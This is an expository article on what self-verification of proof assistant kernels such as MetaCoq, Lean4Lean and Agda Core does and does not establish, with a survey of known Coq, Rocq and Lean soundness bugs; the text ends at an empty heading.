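# Layers of trust in a self-verified proof assistant kernel

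## Proof assistant kernels and the layers beneath a checked proof

A proof assistant is a program for writing mathematical proofs in a formal language and checking them mechanically. Users state definitions and theorems and build the proofs, usually with some automated help, and the program accepts a proof only if each step follows a rule of one fixed logic. Coq (now Rocq), Lean, Agda, Isabelle and HOL Light are among the best known. Mathematicians have used proof assistants on theorems whose proofs are too difficult to check by ordinary refereeing, such as the four colour theorem, and engineers have used them to verify compilers and operating systems.

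A proof assistant's kernel is the part that decides whether a proof passes. Kernels can have bugs, so several groups have used proof assistants to check the assistants' own kernels. The main case for Coq is MetaCoq (now MetaRocq), whose developers wrote the rules of Coq's logic in Coq, programmed a checker for those rules, and proved in Coq that the checker follows them. The value of such a proof is not obvious, since anyone who distrusts Coq has reason to distrust a proof that Coq has checked. However, even a one-line proof depends on several different things, and self-verification can settle doubts about some of them but not others.

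### What the kernel checks

Paulson (2022), in *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture*, distinguishes two things that are both called proofs. The proof document is the script a user types, full of calls to tactics, which are small programs that search for steps. The proof object is the resulting low-level derivation, with every rule of the logic spelled out, and is the only one of the two that the kernel checks.

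In type theory, the family of logics behind Coq, Lean and Agda, a proof object is a term, which is an expression in a small programming language. Every term has a type. For example, the number 3 has the type of natural numbers. Type theorists treat statements as types too. The statement "A implies B", written A → B, is the type of functions that turn any proof of A into a proof of B. Proving a statement A therefore means writing a term t of type A, and checking the proof means checking that t has that type, written t : A.

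Take the statement A → A. Its proof is the function that receives a proof x of A and hands it back, written λx:A. x. The kernel meets the λ, adds "x has type A" to its list of current assumptions, and turns to the body of the function, which is just x. The list gives x the type A. So the whole term is a function from A to A, its type is A → A, and this matches the claim. In symbols, from

Γ, x : A ⊢ x : A

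the kernel may infer

Γ ⊢ (λx:A. x) : A → A,

where Γ stands for whatever assumptions were there before and ⊢ separates assumptions from conclusion. Barendregt and Wiedijk, in *The Challenge of Computer Mathematics*, set out the corresponding rule of ordinary logic: if B follows from Γ together with A, then A → B follows from Γ. The typing rule is the same rule with names attached to the proofs. Had the user offered λx:A. x as a proof of A → B, for some unrelated B, the kernel would have arrived at A → A, found that it differs from the claim, and rejected the term.

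That final comparison is harder than the example suggests, because types can contain programs. In Coq, the proof of 2 + 2 = 4 is the axiom that everything equals itself, applied to 4, and the kernel accepts it because 2 + 2 computes to 4. This relation, in which two terms count as equal because they compute to the same result, is called conversion. Barendregt and Wiedijk trace the idea to what they call the Poincaré Principle, under which certain equations need no proof if an algorithm can check them. They admit that this makes it somewhat harder to keep the checker simple. The kernel of a type theory has to run programs to check proofs, and two of the layers below exist only for that reason.

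### Why the kernel should be small

The Dutch mathematician N.G. de Bruijn conceived Automath in 1968. *Characteristics of de Bruijn's early proof checker Automath* (Geuvers and Nederpelt, 2022) describes it as the first theorem prover that actually worked. Its ideas inspired the calculus of constructions, from which Coq's logic descends. As Barendregt and Wiedijk define it, a proof assistant satisfies the de Bruijn criterion if a small program can check its proofs independently. A proof may take up megabytes, but the program only has to check that each step follows one of a small number of rules, so it can be small enough for a mathematician to inspect.

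The criterion works because a program can decide whether a given object is a proof of a given statement, even though no program can decide, for every statement, whether a proof exists. Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$*, add that the result of checking a candidate proof does not depend on where the candidate came from. A correct checker will reject every wrong candidate, even one proposed by a buggy tactic or a language model.

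*Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, in Hindustan Times, reports that Levent Alpöge, of the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. According to the article, the proof is roughly 17 million lines of Lean, and the non-profit that develops Lean ran it through its checker and declared "full confidence" in it. No human can digest that much code, so anyone who accepts the claim relies on the kernel, and on the formal statement being the Riemann Hypothesis rather than something that resembles it.

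The LCF architecture, which goes back to Robin Milner's work in the 1970s, is a rival design that keeps no proof objects. It has a protected data type of theorems, and only the inference rules can produce a member of that type. A sceptic must trust this kernel, since there is no certificate for another program to check. Paulson therefore treats LCF as an alternative to the de Bruijn criterion, while the survey *QED at Large* (2020) counts Isabelle/HOL and HOL Light, both in the LCF tradition, among the systems that satisfy it. The disagreement is about whether a proof must be kept after it is checked. Both designs are meant "not to abolish trust, but to concentrate it", in the words of the course text *The kernel and the De Bruijn criterion*.

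Kernels vary widely in size. HOL Light's is several hundred lines of OCaml, according to *A Survey on Theorem Provers in Formal Methods* (2019). *Touring the MetaCoq Project* (Sozeau, 2021) puts Coq's at about 20,000 lines of OCaml, plus about 10,000 lines of C for a virtual machine that speeds up conversion. That is too much code to verify by reading, which is a large part of the case for proving the kernel correct.

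### Terms for programs and terms for logics

Proving a kernel correct requires a specification, which is a mathematical definition of the logic's rules. MetaCoq's specification is PCUIC, the Polymorphic Cumulative Calculus of (Co-)Inductive Constructions. A checker is correct if it accepts only what the specification allows, and complete if it also accepts everything the specification allows. The logic under study is the object theory, and the logic used to prove theorems about it is the meta-theory. If someone uses set theory to prove a theorem about Coq, Coq's logic is the object theory and set theory is the meta-theory. In MetaCoq, Coq's logic has both roles, except that the specification leaves out some of its features.

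Normalization, consistency and soundness are properties of a logic itself, independent of any program. A logic is normalizing if every well-typed term reaches a final form after finitely many computation steps. It is consistent if no contradiction is provable in it, which in type theory means that no term has the type False without extra assumptions. It is sound if everything provable in it is true, so that a theorem about the natural numbers holds of them.

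The word "sound" is confusing here because programmers also apply it to checkers. *The Equational Theories Project* (2025) records the usual meaning of "soundness bug" as a kernel error that lets false statements through, including False itself. Lennon-Bertrand (2025), in *What does it take to certify a conversion checker?*, more carefully splits the claim about a program into three properties. Positive soundness means that the program is right when it answers "yes", negative soundness that it is right when it answers "no", and termination that it always answers. Together they give completeness. These properties all relate a program to a set of rules, and the rules themselves may be inconsistent. A checker with positive soundness for an inconsistent logic would accept proofs of False and still meet its specification. From here on, "soundness" refers only to logics, and "checker correctness"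 refers to what Lennon-Bertrand calls positive soundness.

Consistency is weaker than soundness, but the difference vanishes for an important class of statements, the $\Pi_1$ statements. These have the form "every number passes this test", where the test is mechanical. Kang and Kim give the example that no input makes a certain program misbehave. A $\Sigma_1$ statement has the form "some number passes this test". Any theory with a modest amount of arithmetic proves every true $\Sigma_1$ statement, because it can carry out the test on the number in question. *A Mechanised Proof of Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems using Nominal Isabelle* (Paulson, 2021) includes this result among the milestones of its formalisation. If such a theory proved a false $\Pi_1$ statement, it would also prove the negation, which is a true $\Sigma_1$ statement, and so it would be inconsistent. Every $\Pi_1$ statement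 that a consistent theory of this kind proves is therefore true. However, the theory can still prove a false $\Sigma_1$ statement, such as that a program halts when it in fact runs forever.

### The layers in order

Six layers lie between a kernel's acceptance of a proof and the truth of the theorem, from the hardware up to the meaning of the logic.

1. The machine and compiler run the kernel as its source code prescribes. If this fails, a computer can report success on a proof that the source code would reject.
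2. The checker meets the specification. If this fails, the kernel can accept a term that the rules of the logic do not allow.
3. The computation rules are well behaved, in that the order of steps does not affect the result and a term keeps its type as it computes. If this fails, whether two types count as equal can depend on the route the checker takes, or a proof can compute into something that no longer proves its statement.
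4. The logic has normalization. If this fails, the checker can run forever on a well-typed term, and the usual argument for consistency goes too.
5. The logic is consistent. If this fails, every statement has a proof, and a correct and complete checker will accept it.
6. The logic is sound. If this fails, the system can certify a false theorem although it never contradicts itself.

Layers 1 and 2 concern a program, and layers 3 to 6 concern a logic. Sozeau likewise distinguishes the Trusted Code Base (the implementation) from the Trusted Theory Base (the mathematical foundations). "Trusted" is slightly misleading in both terms. As *Metamath Zero* (2019) points out, trusted code is code that correctness depends on, whether or not it deserves trust.

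Coq's failures have mostly come from layer 2. Sozeau wrote in 2021 that users report an accepted proof of False at least once a year, generally because of programming errors or unforeseen interactions between subsystems. In thirty years nobody had found an inconsistency in the rules themselves, except where a new axiom violated an assumption behind one of the kernel's tests, and the developers had never been able to trace any inconsistency to the OCaml compiler. The first layer is still not safe in general. *Metamath Zero* describes how undefined behaviour anywhere in a C++ program can corrupt the whole run, including the kernel, and recommends running the checker in its own process.

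Lean has recently had the same kind of trouble. In July 2026, it issued a release to fix a kernel bug that let a malicious program get a proof of False, or of anything else, accepted (Lean 2026). The kernel's handling of certain nested data types had bypassed the type checker. A common answer to such bugs, also given by Hindustan Times, is to run several kernels written by different programmers, since they are unlikely to share a mistake. The external checker nanoda did not have this bug, but it had a different one, and Ramana Kumar, who discovered the first, demonstrated a proof term that exploited both at once. Independent checkers protect well against accidents but less well against someone trying to get a false proof accepted.

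Lennon-Bertrand's work shows why layers 3 and 4 should be kept separate. For a version of Martin-Löf type theory, a smaller relative of Coq's logic, he proved that checker correctness follows from a layer 3 property: if two function types are equal, then so are their argument types and their result types. He needed normalization only to show that the checker always stops. A checker can therefore be right whenever it answers "yes", even if nobody has proved that it always stops.

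If a definition is wrong, a theorem about it can pass all six layers and still mean nothing of interest. Paulson calls this the most important concern, and finds it worst where people formalise real-world matters such as computer security.

### Two theorems about provability

Mathematics partly determines what a system can establish about its own layers. Let T be a theory that contains enough arithmetic to reason about its own proofs, and whose axioms a program can recognise. Proofs in T are finite strings of symbols, so one can encode them as numbers. For a sentence A, let □A be the arithmetical sentence "some number encodes a proof of A in T". Writing □A out in full requires definitions that Paulson likens to a computer program of many pages. For Coq, MetaCoq's specification supplies these definitions, and □A becomes the claim that some term has type A under the rules of PCUIC. Let ⊥ be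 a contradiction. Then ¬□⊥ states that T is consistent.

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem: if T is consistent, then T does not prove ¬□⊥.

Löb's theorem: for every sentence A, if T proves □A → A, then T proves A.

The schema □A → A, "if A is provable in T, then A", is called the reflection principle. By Löb's theorem, T proves an instance of it only when T already proves A, which makes the instance useless, even though the principle seems like the least we could expect T to prove about its own proofs. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is the special case where A is ⊥, because □⊥ → ⊥ is equivalent to ¬□⊥.

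Gödel's theorem also yields a theory that is consistent but unsound. The theory consists of Peano arithmetic, the standard theory of the natural numbers, and the axiom that Peano arithmetic is inconsistent. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, so is this theory, since otherwise Peano arithmetic would prove its own consistency. But the theory proves the false $\Sigma_1$ sentence that some number encodes a proof of a contradiction in Peano arithmetic.

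These theorems rule out self-verification at some layers but not others. As Lennon-Bertrand notes, no system can prove a property of itself that implies its own consistency, unless it is inconsistent and so proves everything. This rules out layer 5 and, because normalization implies consistency, layer 4. Soundness also implies consistency. The closest T comes to asserting its own soundness is through instances of the reflection principle, and by Löb's theorem T can prove such an instance only for a sentence it already proves. Neither theorem prevents the system from proving that a checker meets its specification. "Coq has verified its own kernel" could thus be true of layer 2 and impossible for layer 5, so the claim is ambiguous unless the layer is specified. The same ambiguity affects an agent that acts on what it has proved, or that builds a successor to do so, because a given self-verification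 may not reach the layers the agent needs.

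## Read the theorem: what was proved about which program

MetaCoq's central theorem belongs to layer 2, the match between a checker and a specification. It concerns a type checker that the MetaCoq team wrote in Coq's own programming language, modelled on the OCaml kernel but separate from it. *Coq Coq Correct!* (Sozeau, Boulier et al., 2020) proves that this checker accepts only terms that the rules of the logic allow. *Correct and Complete Type Checking and Certified Erasure for Coq, in Coq* (Sozeau, Forster et al., 2024) also proves the converse, that it accepts every term the rules allow. How useful these results are depends on what the rules are and on which of Coq's actual bugs such a theorem would have prevented.

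### Coq's rules as a definition in Coq

PCUIC represents terms with a data type that, in the 2020 version, has thirteen constructors, one for each way of building an expression: variables, universes, function types, functions, local definitions, applications, references to constants, to data types and to their constructors, case analysis, record projections, and recursive and corecursive definitions. A variable is a number, its de Bruijn index, which counts outwards through the enclosing binders starting from 0. Names are kept only for printing. The function λx:A. x becomes roughly `tLambda x A (tRel 0)`, where `tRel 0` is the variable that the nearest λ introduces. With this representation, a kernel must renumber variables whenever it moves a term under a binder or substitutes one term into another, and several of Coq's worst bugs are mistakes in that renumbering.

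Next comes the typing judgement

Σ ; Γ ⊢ t : T,

which means that t has type T in the global environment Σ and the local context Γ. Σ holds the definitions, axioms and data types declared so far, and Γ holds the current assumptions. In Coq the judgement is itself a type. Its members are derivations, and each typing rule is a constructor that builds a larger derivation from smaller ones. Three of the rules, in ordinary notation:

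- Function: if Σ ; Γ ⊢ A : s for some universe s, and Σ ; Γ, x : A ⊢ t : B, then Σ ; Γ ⊢ λx:A. t : Πx:A. B.
- Application: if Σ ; Γ ⊢ t : Πx:A. B and Σ ; Γ ⊢ u : A, then Σ ; Γ ⊢ t u : B{x := u}.
- Cumulativity: if Σ ; Γ ⊢ t : A, and Σ ; Γ ⊢ A ≤ B for a well-formed type B, then Σ ; Γ ⊢ t : B.

Πx:A. B is the type of functions whose result type B may depend on the argument x. If B does not depend on x, this is just A → B. Sozeau defines A ≤ B as conversion, meaning that computation steps, taken forwards or backwards, link the two terms, except that universes on the left may be smaller than those on the right.

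A specification can be simpler than an implementation because it doesn't have to run fast. For example, Coq does not make users number their universes. It collects constraints such as u < v, and must reject any set of constraints that would let a universe contain itself. The specification counts a set of constraints as consistent if some assignment of integers to the universes satisfies them all, while the kernel builds a graph of the constraints and looks for cycles. The pair u < v and v < u fails both tests, since no integers satisfy it and its graph has a cycle. MetaCoq's specification contains only the integer definition, which a reader can easily judge, and the team proves that the graph algorithm agrees with it.

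*The MetaCoq Project*, a 2021 talk by Tabareau, Winterhalter and colleagues, puts the rules for typing, reduction and cumulativity at about 1,000 lines. The whole development at the time had 30,000 lines of specification and 60,000 lines of proof. To understand what the theorem claims, a reader needs to read those 1,000 lines, which are far shorter than the kernel's source code.

Nobody had a complete description of Coq's logic. Tabareau and colleagues called the reference manual "semi-formal and partial", and Sozeau reports that the team had to reverse-engineer the treatment of some data types from the OCaml code, because the published theory covered an idealised version. For those parts, the specification is not independent of the code, so the team could have copied a conceptual mistake by the OCaml programmers into the rules and then proved a checker correct against those rules.

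### Correctness and completeness

Write check(Σ, Γ, t, T) for the checker's answer when someone claims that t has type T. For a well-formed environment, context and type, the two theorems are:

Correctness: if check(Σ, Γ, t, T) = yes, then Σ ; Γ ⊢ t : T.

Completeness: if Σ ; Γ ⊢ t : T, then check(Σ, Γ, t, T) = yes.

The correctness and completeness proofs both assume that PCUIC is normalizing and that the guard condition behaves reasonably. Correctness protects users from false theorems, but a checker that rejects everything is also correct. Completeness rules out such a checker because it requires that every valid proof be accepted. If completeness fails, a user with a legitimate proof gets an error message, which is annoying but not dangerous.

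MetaCoq's developers did not write a yes/no program first and reason about it afterwards. They gave the program a type that forces it to return evidence. Tabareau and colleagues show this for the conversion test, isconv. It takes two terms u and v together with their typing derivations, and its result has the type

(u ≡ v) + ¬(u ≡ v).

The plus sign means that the result is either a proof that u and v are convertible or a proof that assuming they are convertible leads to a contradiction, labelled so that the caller knows which. If a programmer writes "yes" or "no" in some branch without the corresponding proof, Coq reports a type error.

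### Why the answers need theorems about the logic

To check t : A, the program infers a type B for t and then tests whether B ≤ A. To do this, it evaluates both types just far enough to see their outermost shape, compares the shapes, and then compares the parts. Given Πx:A₁. B₁ and Πx:A₂. B₂, it compares A₁ with A₂ and then B₁ with B₂.

A "yes" answer is easy to justify here, since evidence for the parts combines into evidence for the whole. A "no" answer is harder to justify. If A₁ and A₂ are not convertible, the program should conclude that the two function types are not convertible either, but conversion permits steps in both directions, so some long chain of steps might still connect them. Confluence rules this out. It is the property that if a term computes to both u and v, then u and v both compute to some common term. It follows that any two convertible terms compute to a common term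 (still allowing for universes). A function type can only compute to another function type, by steps inside its parts. So if the two function types computed to a common term, A₁ and A₂ would too, which would make them convertible and contradict the assumption.

The team proved confluence with Takahashi's version of the Tait–Martin-Löf method. It uses a parallel step t ⇛ u, which may carry out any number of the computations visible in t at once, and a function ρ, which carries out all of them. The main lemma is that t ⇛ u implies u ⇛ ρ(t), because one more parallel step can do whatever the first left undone. So if two different parallel steps start from t, both results can reach ρ(t) in one more step. Coq's local definitions complicate this. If the context contains x := d, then d can compute as well, and two sequences of steps may end up with different versions of x. The team therefore let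 the context compute along with the term.

The checker also needs type preservation, the layer 3 property that a term keeps its type as it computes. Each computation step produces a new term, and isconv requires a typing derivation for it. In 2020 Sozeau and colleagues still assumed type preservation while they worked on a proof, and they had the proof by 2021.

Finally, the proof needs principal types. Because of cumulativity a term can have many types, so when the program infers B for t and finds that B ≤ A fails, t might still have type A. A type B of t is principal if B ≤ A for every type A of t. If the inferred type is principal, the failure of B ≤ A shows that t : A has no derivation. Lennon-Bertrand (2021), in *Complete Bidirectional Typing for the Calculus of Inductive Constructions*, supplied the tool for proving principality. The cumulativity rule is awkward because it can apply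 anywhere in a derivation. He confined it to fixed places by splitting the typing judgement into inferring a type and checking against a given one, with an intermediate judgement for cases where the inferred type must first compute to a particular shape. He then proved in Coq that the restricted system still types every term that the ordinary rules do.

### A bogus proof of False

In Coq, False is a data type with no constructors, and True has one constructor, I. Suppose someone submits the term (λx:False. x) I as a proof of False. The function has type False → False, so the whole term would have type False if its argument did.

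The checker infers False → False for the function and True for the argument, then tests whether True ≤ False. Neither type can reduce any further, and they refer to different data types, so the test fails and the checker returns "no", with a proof that the term does not have type False.

Suppose a programmer forgets to compare the argument's type with the type the function expects. In OCaml this mistake compiles, and the resulting kernel accepts (λx:False. x) I as a proof of False. In MetaCoq the "yes" branch must contain a derivation of Σ ; Γ ⊢ (λx:False. x) I : False. The application rule requires a derivation that I has type False, but the programmer has only a derivation that I has type True, so Coq rejects the checker before anyone can run it.

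A mistake in the rules is another matter. PCUIC gives each universe a type one level up, so that Type at level i is a member of Type at level i + 1. Imagine a specification whose author wrote i in both places. Hurkens' paradox, a type-theoretic descendant of Russell's, would then provide a term p with type False, and every step of its derivation would obey the rules as written. A checker that is correct and complete for those rules has to accept p. What correctness provides is

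check(Σ, Γ, p, False) = yes ⟹ Σ ; Γ ⊢ p : False,

where Σ contains no axioms and Γ is empty. Consistency is the claim that no such p exists, and it does not follow. The theorem excludes acceptance without a derivation; it does not exclude that a derivation exists. Sozeau and colleagues point this out themselves in 2020, adding that if one of their assumptions about the logic turned out false, Coq would have a more serious problem than a faulty checker.

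### The record of critical bugs

The Coq developers keep a public list of critical bugs found since version 8.0. Debian's copy of *critical-bugs.md* from version 8.20 lists 49 fixed bugs and six not yet fixed. That is rather more than the one a year that papers usually quote. Many entries carry a note that nobody would trigger the bug by chance.

One bug was a substitution missing from the body of a let, which introduces a local definition such as y := n + 1. When someone uses the surrounding definition with 5 in place of n, the kernel has to replace n with 5 inside the let as well, but the code for `match`, Coq's case analysis, omitted this in one place. Because the kernel represents variables as numbers, the leftover n points to whatever is at that position in the new context instead of showing up as an undefined name, so the kernel can compute a wrong type for the `match`. This could lead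 to a proof of False. Releases in the 8.3 and 8.4 series had the bug until Herbelin found and fixed it in November 2015. A proof in MetaCoq's style would have exposed it, because the typing rule for `match` gives the type with the substitution carried out, and the program would have no derivation to return for the different type it computed.

The same holds for an entry in which the kernel simplified the universe Set+2 to Set+1. The specification assigns Set the value 0, so Set+2 has the value 2 and Set+1 has the value 1, and no one could have proved that the simplification preserves values.

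The theorem would not have ruled out a bug that had probably been in Coq since version 5.10 and that Barras fixed in 2008. The code for the guard condition did not renumber some variables when it moved a term under a binder. MetaCoq treats the guard condition as a black box that returns yes or no, so the proof does not cover this code. The theorem also would not have ruled out a bug in which Coq computed universe constraints for modules but did not save them to compiled files. Tassi found that bug by running Coq's separate checker, coqchk, on a large mathematical library. According to the list, someone could have exploited it by mistake.

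Five of the 49 fixed entries concern modules. Three more concern template polymorphism, an older mechanism that adjusts the universe of a data type to its parameters. Another nineteen are listed under "conversion machines", and most of those concern the fast evaluators or built-in integers, floating-point numbers and arrays. MetaCoq covers neither modules nor template polymorphism, and Sozeau states that it does not formalise the fast conversion checks. Roughly half of the fixed bugs are therefore in parts of the checker that the theorem does not cover. The theorem is still valuable for the other half, but "the checker is verified" does not mean that all the bugs of the last twenty years would have been impossible.

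### Kernel bugs of 2026

Recent bugs in Rocq are even less favourable to the theorem, because most are in the guard condition. The security firm VulnCheck describes one that was present from Coq 8.20 until Rocq 9.2.0. When several recursive functions call each other, the kernel needs to know which of their parameters stay fixed, but it checked only the functions that call themselves. If there were none, it wrongly concluded that every parameter was fixed. An argument could then grow from call to call while the kernel treated it as shrinking. This allowed a number equal to its own successor, and from that a proof of False. Rocq's command for listing the axioms behind a proof reports none for this one.

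VulnCheck's *Rocq Prover before 9.2.0 Guard Checker Accepts Fixpoint* describes a related bug that affected every version before 9.2.0, and credits Tristan Stérin and Jonathan Brossard. When a recursive function passed itself as an argument to another recursive function, the kernel did not follow the calls made inside the second function. Red Hat explains that the result is a type equal to its own negation. VulnCheck's *Rocq Prover through 9.2.0 Guard Checker Trusts Corrupted Recursive Tree After Transport* describes another bug and credits Yann Leray and Brossard. In this case, the kernel relied on information about a data type after rewriting along an equality had made that information obsolete.

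A MetaCoq-style theorem would have ruled out none of the three errors. The typing rule for recursive definitions depends on the guard condition, so if the guard condition wrongly admits a function, that function is well-typed according to the specification. The proof of False then has a typing derivation, and a correct checker accepts it. Relative to the theorem, the programming error in the kernel is therefore an error in the logic.

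VulnCheck also lists a Rocq bug with a different cause. A user can switch off universe checking inside a module, and Rocq should switch it back on when the module ends. Rocq restored the main setting but not a second copy kept with the universe graph. It then reported the check as enabled while accepting terms that violated it, including Hurkens' paradox. The theorem does not cover this bug either, because it leaves out modules and the kernel's changeable settings. A proof about a kernel with modules would have to show that the two copies always agree, so it would presumably have failed.

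Lean's bugs from the same summer seem to make a better case for verification. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), Patrick Hulin found one with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. The fix makes the kernel reject certain definitions whose value contains a free variable, a variable that nothing in the definition introduces. A typing rule for top-level definitions requires the value to have a type in the empty context, where a free variable has none, so an attempt to prove the kernel correct would have failed at this point. The practical danger was small because the attacker's program had to run in the same process as the kernel, where it already had cruder ways to get a false proof accepted.

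The bug with nested data types, which Ramana Kumar combined with one in the external checker nanoda, was more serious. It first appeared in a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, which Kumar produced with AI assistance and published on 25 July 2026. According to Lean's postmortem, which a forum user excerpts in skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of False three days later, and the developers pushed a fix within an hour of his report. Lean's *Test "nested-unused-param"*, a regression test for checkers, explains the mechanism. Suppose a data type E has a constructor that mentions L (E w) b, where L is another data type. The kernel replaces this expression with an auxiliary type and checks that type. If b does not occur in the auxiliary type, the kernel never checks b. In the exploit, b was an ill-typed term that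 applied the projection of one record type to a value of another. A verified checker could not have returned "yes" with a derivation, because it would have needed a derivation for b, and none exists. So a MetaCoq-style theorem would have ruled out this bug, if its specification included nested data types.

The developers then reviewed the kernel more widely. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) lists fixes for five problems labelled as soundness problems, including the two above, and for one possible soundness problem. In one of the others, the kernel failed to detect that a universe expression may denote Prop, the universe of propositions. In another, users' names could clash with names that the kernel generates internally. A correctness proof would probably have exposed both, since it must cover every value that a universe expression can take and show that generated names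 are not already in use. The fifth is in the module system, so whether a proof would have exposed it depends on whether the proof covers modules.

A proof that a checker is correct needs a specification, and Lean's is incomplete. Lean's *Test "nested-nonuniform-param"* contains a declaration that is not known to lead to a contradiction, but nobody has decided whether a checker should accept it, so either answer counts as a pass. Two checkers can therefore disagree about it without either having a bug, and writing a full specification would force a decision.

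Some failures fall outside any theorem about a kernel. In September 2026, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* showed a nonsensical proof of Fermat's Last Theorem with Lean's mark of approval next to it. The company had found the underlying flaw while experimenting with GPT-5.6 for code review. The flaw is in a low-level function for cutting up strings, and Trail of Bits stresses that the kernel's logic is not at fault. In 2020, Sozeau and colleagues found it somewhat reassuring that critical bugs were very unlikely to turn up by accident. Hulin, Kumar and Trail of Bits all worked with AI systems, so this is probably less reassuring now.

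### An error that the proof uncovered

The MetaCoq team also found a fault in Coq itself, although not one that allowed false theorems to be proved. They were trying to prove that bidirectional typing is complete and could not prove the case for `match`.

At the time, a `match` carried a full description of its result type, including the types of the variables in it. In a `match` on an equality proof, this description might contain the type eq A t y while the proof had type eq A′ t y, where A and A′ differ in their choice of universe. The two types are close enough for the typing rules to permit the `match`, but descriptions built from A and from A′ are not convertible, so Coq's checker could reject a term that the rules allowed. Tabareau and colleagues add that type preservation failed in Coq for the same reason, so that a well-typed term could lose its type when computed, which is a failure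 at layer 3 as well as layer 2.

A quick repair would have required another property of the logic, which the team could not prove by induction. Herbelin had proposed a different representation, in which a `match` stores only the parameters of the data type and Coq reconstructs the rest when needed, so there is no second copy of the type that could differ from the first. Pédrot implemented this, the completeness proof succeeded, and Coq 8.14 included the change. Testing would probably not have found the fault, because it appears only where universes, `match` and computation interact. Its discovery is perhaps the best evidence that the specification describes Coq closely enough to be useful, since a proof about an idealised calculus would not have revealed it.

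### How far MetaRocq, Lean4Lean and Agda Core have come

As of the 2024 article, MetaCoq's theorem does not cover modules, template polymorphism or η-conversion, the rule that f and λx. f x count as equal. In 2021 the specification also lacked rules for built-in integers and floating-point numbers and for SProp, a universe in which any two proofs of a statement count as equal. The 2024 article is still the one to cite for MetaRocq today. It proves correctness and completeness for most of the core calculus, under the two assumptions about normalization and the guard condition.

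Lean4Lean is more developed as a program, but less has been proved about it. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro 2024) describes a complete checker for Lean 4, written in Lean, that can process the entire mathematical library Mathlib and takes 20 to 50 per cent longer than the official kernel. Carneiro also defined Lean's typing rules in Lean and proved some basic facts about them, such as that substitution preserves typing. He had not proved the checker correct, because the proof needs several properties that he could only conjecture. One is unique typing, which means that any two types of the same term are equal. Another is that equal function types have equal parts. Lennon-Bertrand later derived checker correctness from this second property, which MetaCoq obtains from confluence.

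Carneiro had earlier published a proof of these properties, and while formalising it he found an error. The proof sorted derivations into levels and needed the result of a substitution to stay at the higher of the two levels involved, max(i, j), but the construction only gives i + j. He still expects the conjectures to hold, and his argument for Lean's consistency can avoid them. A correctness proof for the checker cannot, at least not entirely. (Lean also lacks normalization, which removes one of the tools that MetaCoq relies on.)

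*Building a Correct-by-Construction Type Checker for a Dependently Typed Core Language* (Liesnikov and Cockx, 2025) presents Agda Core, which handles a subset of Agda's internal language, with universes, dependent functions and simple data types. The checker returns a typing derivation for every term it accepts, so it is correct in the same sense as MetaCoq's. When it rejects a term, it returns only an error, not a proof that the term is ill-typed. Liesnikov and Cockx did not prove completeness or any theorems about the logic. The checker limits the number of computation steps and gives up when it reaches the limit, so it needs no normalization assumption.

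This makes Agda Core much less work than MetaCoq, which has taken a team many years. Liesnikov and Cockx openly say that, in exchange, their checker does not test whether recursive definitions terminate or whether data types satisfy the usual restriction on referring to themselves. Their rules therefore include nothing to prevent a derivation of False.

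## Check who verified the proof and which program actually runs

MetaCoq's theorem is about a function written in Coq's own programming language. Before anyone can run that function on large proofs, an extractor has to translate it into another language, and a compiler has to turn the result into machine code. The theorem applies to the extracted code only if the translation is correct. By default, Coq users run a different program, a kernel that the Coq developers wrote by hand in OCaml, which the theorem doesn't cover.

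### The kernel that users run

The OCaml part of the kernel still seems to be close to the 20,000 lines that Sozeau gave in 2021. *MetaRocq* (Tabareau, Winterhalter and colleagues, 2025), a talk from September 2025, gives 18,000 lines, but *Coq Coq Codet!* (Sozeau, Forster and colleagues, 2019) had already given that number, so it is probably not a new count.

Users can run the verified checker, but the OCaml kernel still decides what enters a development. According to the project's README, which Gitpedia mirrors, the command `MetaRocq SafeCheck` runs the extracted checker on a term from inside Rocq. In 2020, Sozeau and colleagues timed both programs on a proof that every isomorphism can be turned into an equivalence. The extracted checker took 0.015 seconds and the kernel took 0.002. They attributed the difference partly to their checker looking up definitions in a plain list, where Coq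 uses hash maps.

Missing features are a bigger obstacle than speed. Carneiro pointed out that they kept MetaCoq from checking even Coq's standard library as of 2024. In the 2025 talk, Tabareau and colleagues still describe replacing the OCaml kernel with a verified core as their goal. They put the whole development at 250,000 lines and the OCaml code extracted from it at about 100,000, several times the size of the kernel. The extracted code is too long to verify by reading, so confidence in it has to come from the proof and the translation into OCaml.

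### An unverified kernel accepted the proof

The old kernel accepted the proof that the new checker is correct, but the old kernel is the program that people had doubts about in the first place.

This is less damaging than it sounds, because whether P is a valid derivation doesn't depend on which program checked it. If K has a bug in its treatment of modules but no step of P involves the bug, P is as good as if a perfect kernel had accepted it. P is invalid only if K accepted an invalid step. Even then V might be correct, but nobody would have a proof of that.

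We therefore need to estimate how likely P is to rely on a bug in K. This could happen by accident somewhere in 250,000 lines, but it is not very likely, because Coq's critical bugs rarely turn up by accident and the MetaCoq team was trying to prove a theorem, not to break the kernel. The risk would be higher if a program had found the proof by searching for anything K accepts, because such a search can find a proof that relies on a kernel bug without anyone intending it.

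Re-checking P with another program K′ lowers the risk, because both programs would have to accept an invalid step. If K wrongly accepts P with probability a and K′ with probability b, and their errors are independent, both wrongly accept it with probability ab. Independence is the assumption most likely to fail. Coq's separate checker, coqchk, for example, reuses much of the kernel's code and will repeat many of its mistakes. Carneiro lists independent reimplementation, testing and formal verification among the main ways to prevent or catch kernel errors, but concedes that there are reasons not to write a truly independent checker for Lean in Lean.

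Running the same kernel twice also has some value. The tool lean4checker feeds compiled Lean files back to Lean's official kernel. This catches a program that added a theorem to the environment without calling the kernel, but it can't expose an error in the kernel's rules.

In *Self-Certification* (2012), Strub and colleagues use a second system more neatly. They describe a type checker for the language F\*, written in F\*, whose specification requires it to compute valid typing derivations. They ran the checker on its own source code, exported the resulting derivation to Coq, and had Coq check it. Because they had also formalised the theory of F\* in Coq, they could conclude there that the checker is correct. That conclusion depends on Coq accepting the derivation, which serves as the certificate.

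### Could the verified checker check its own proof?

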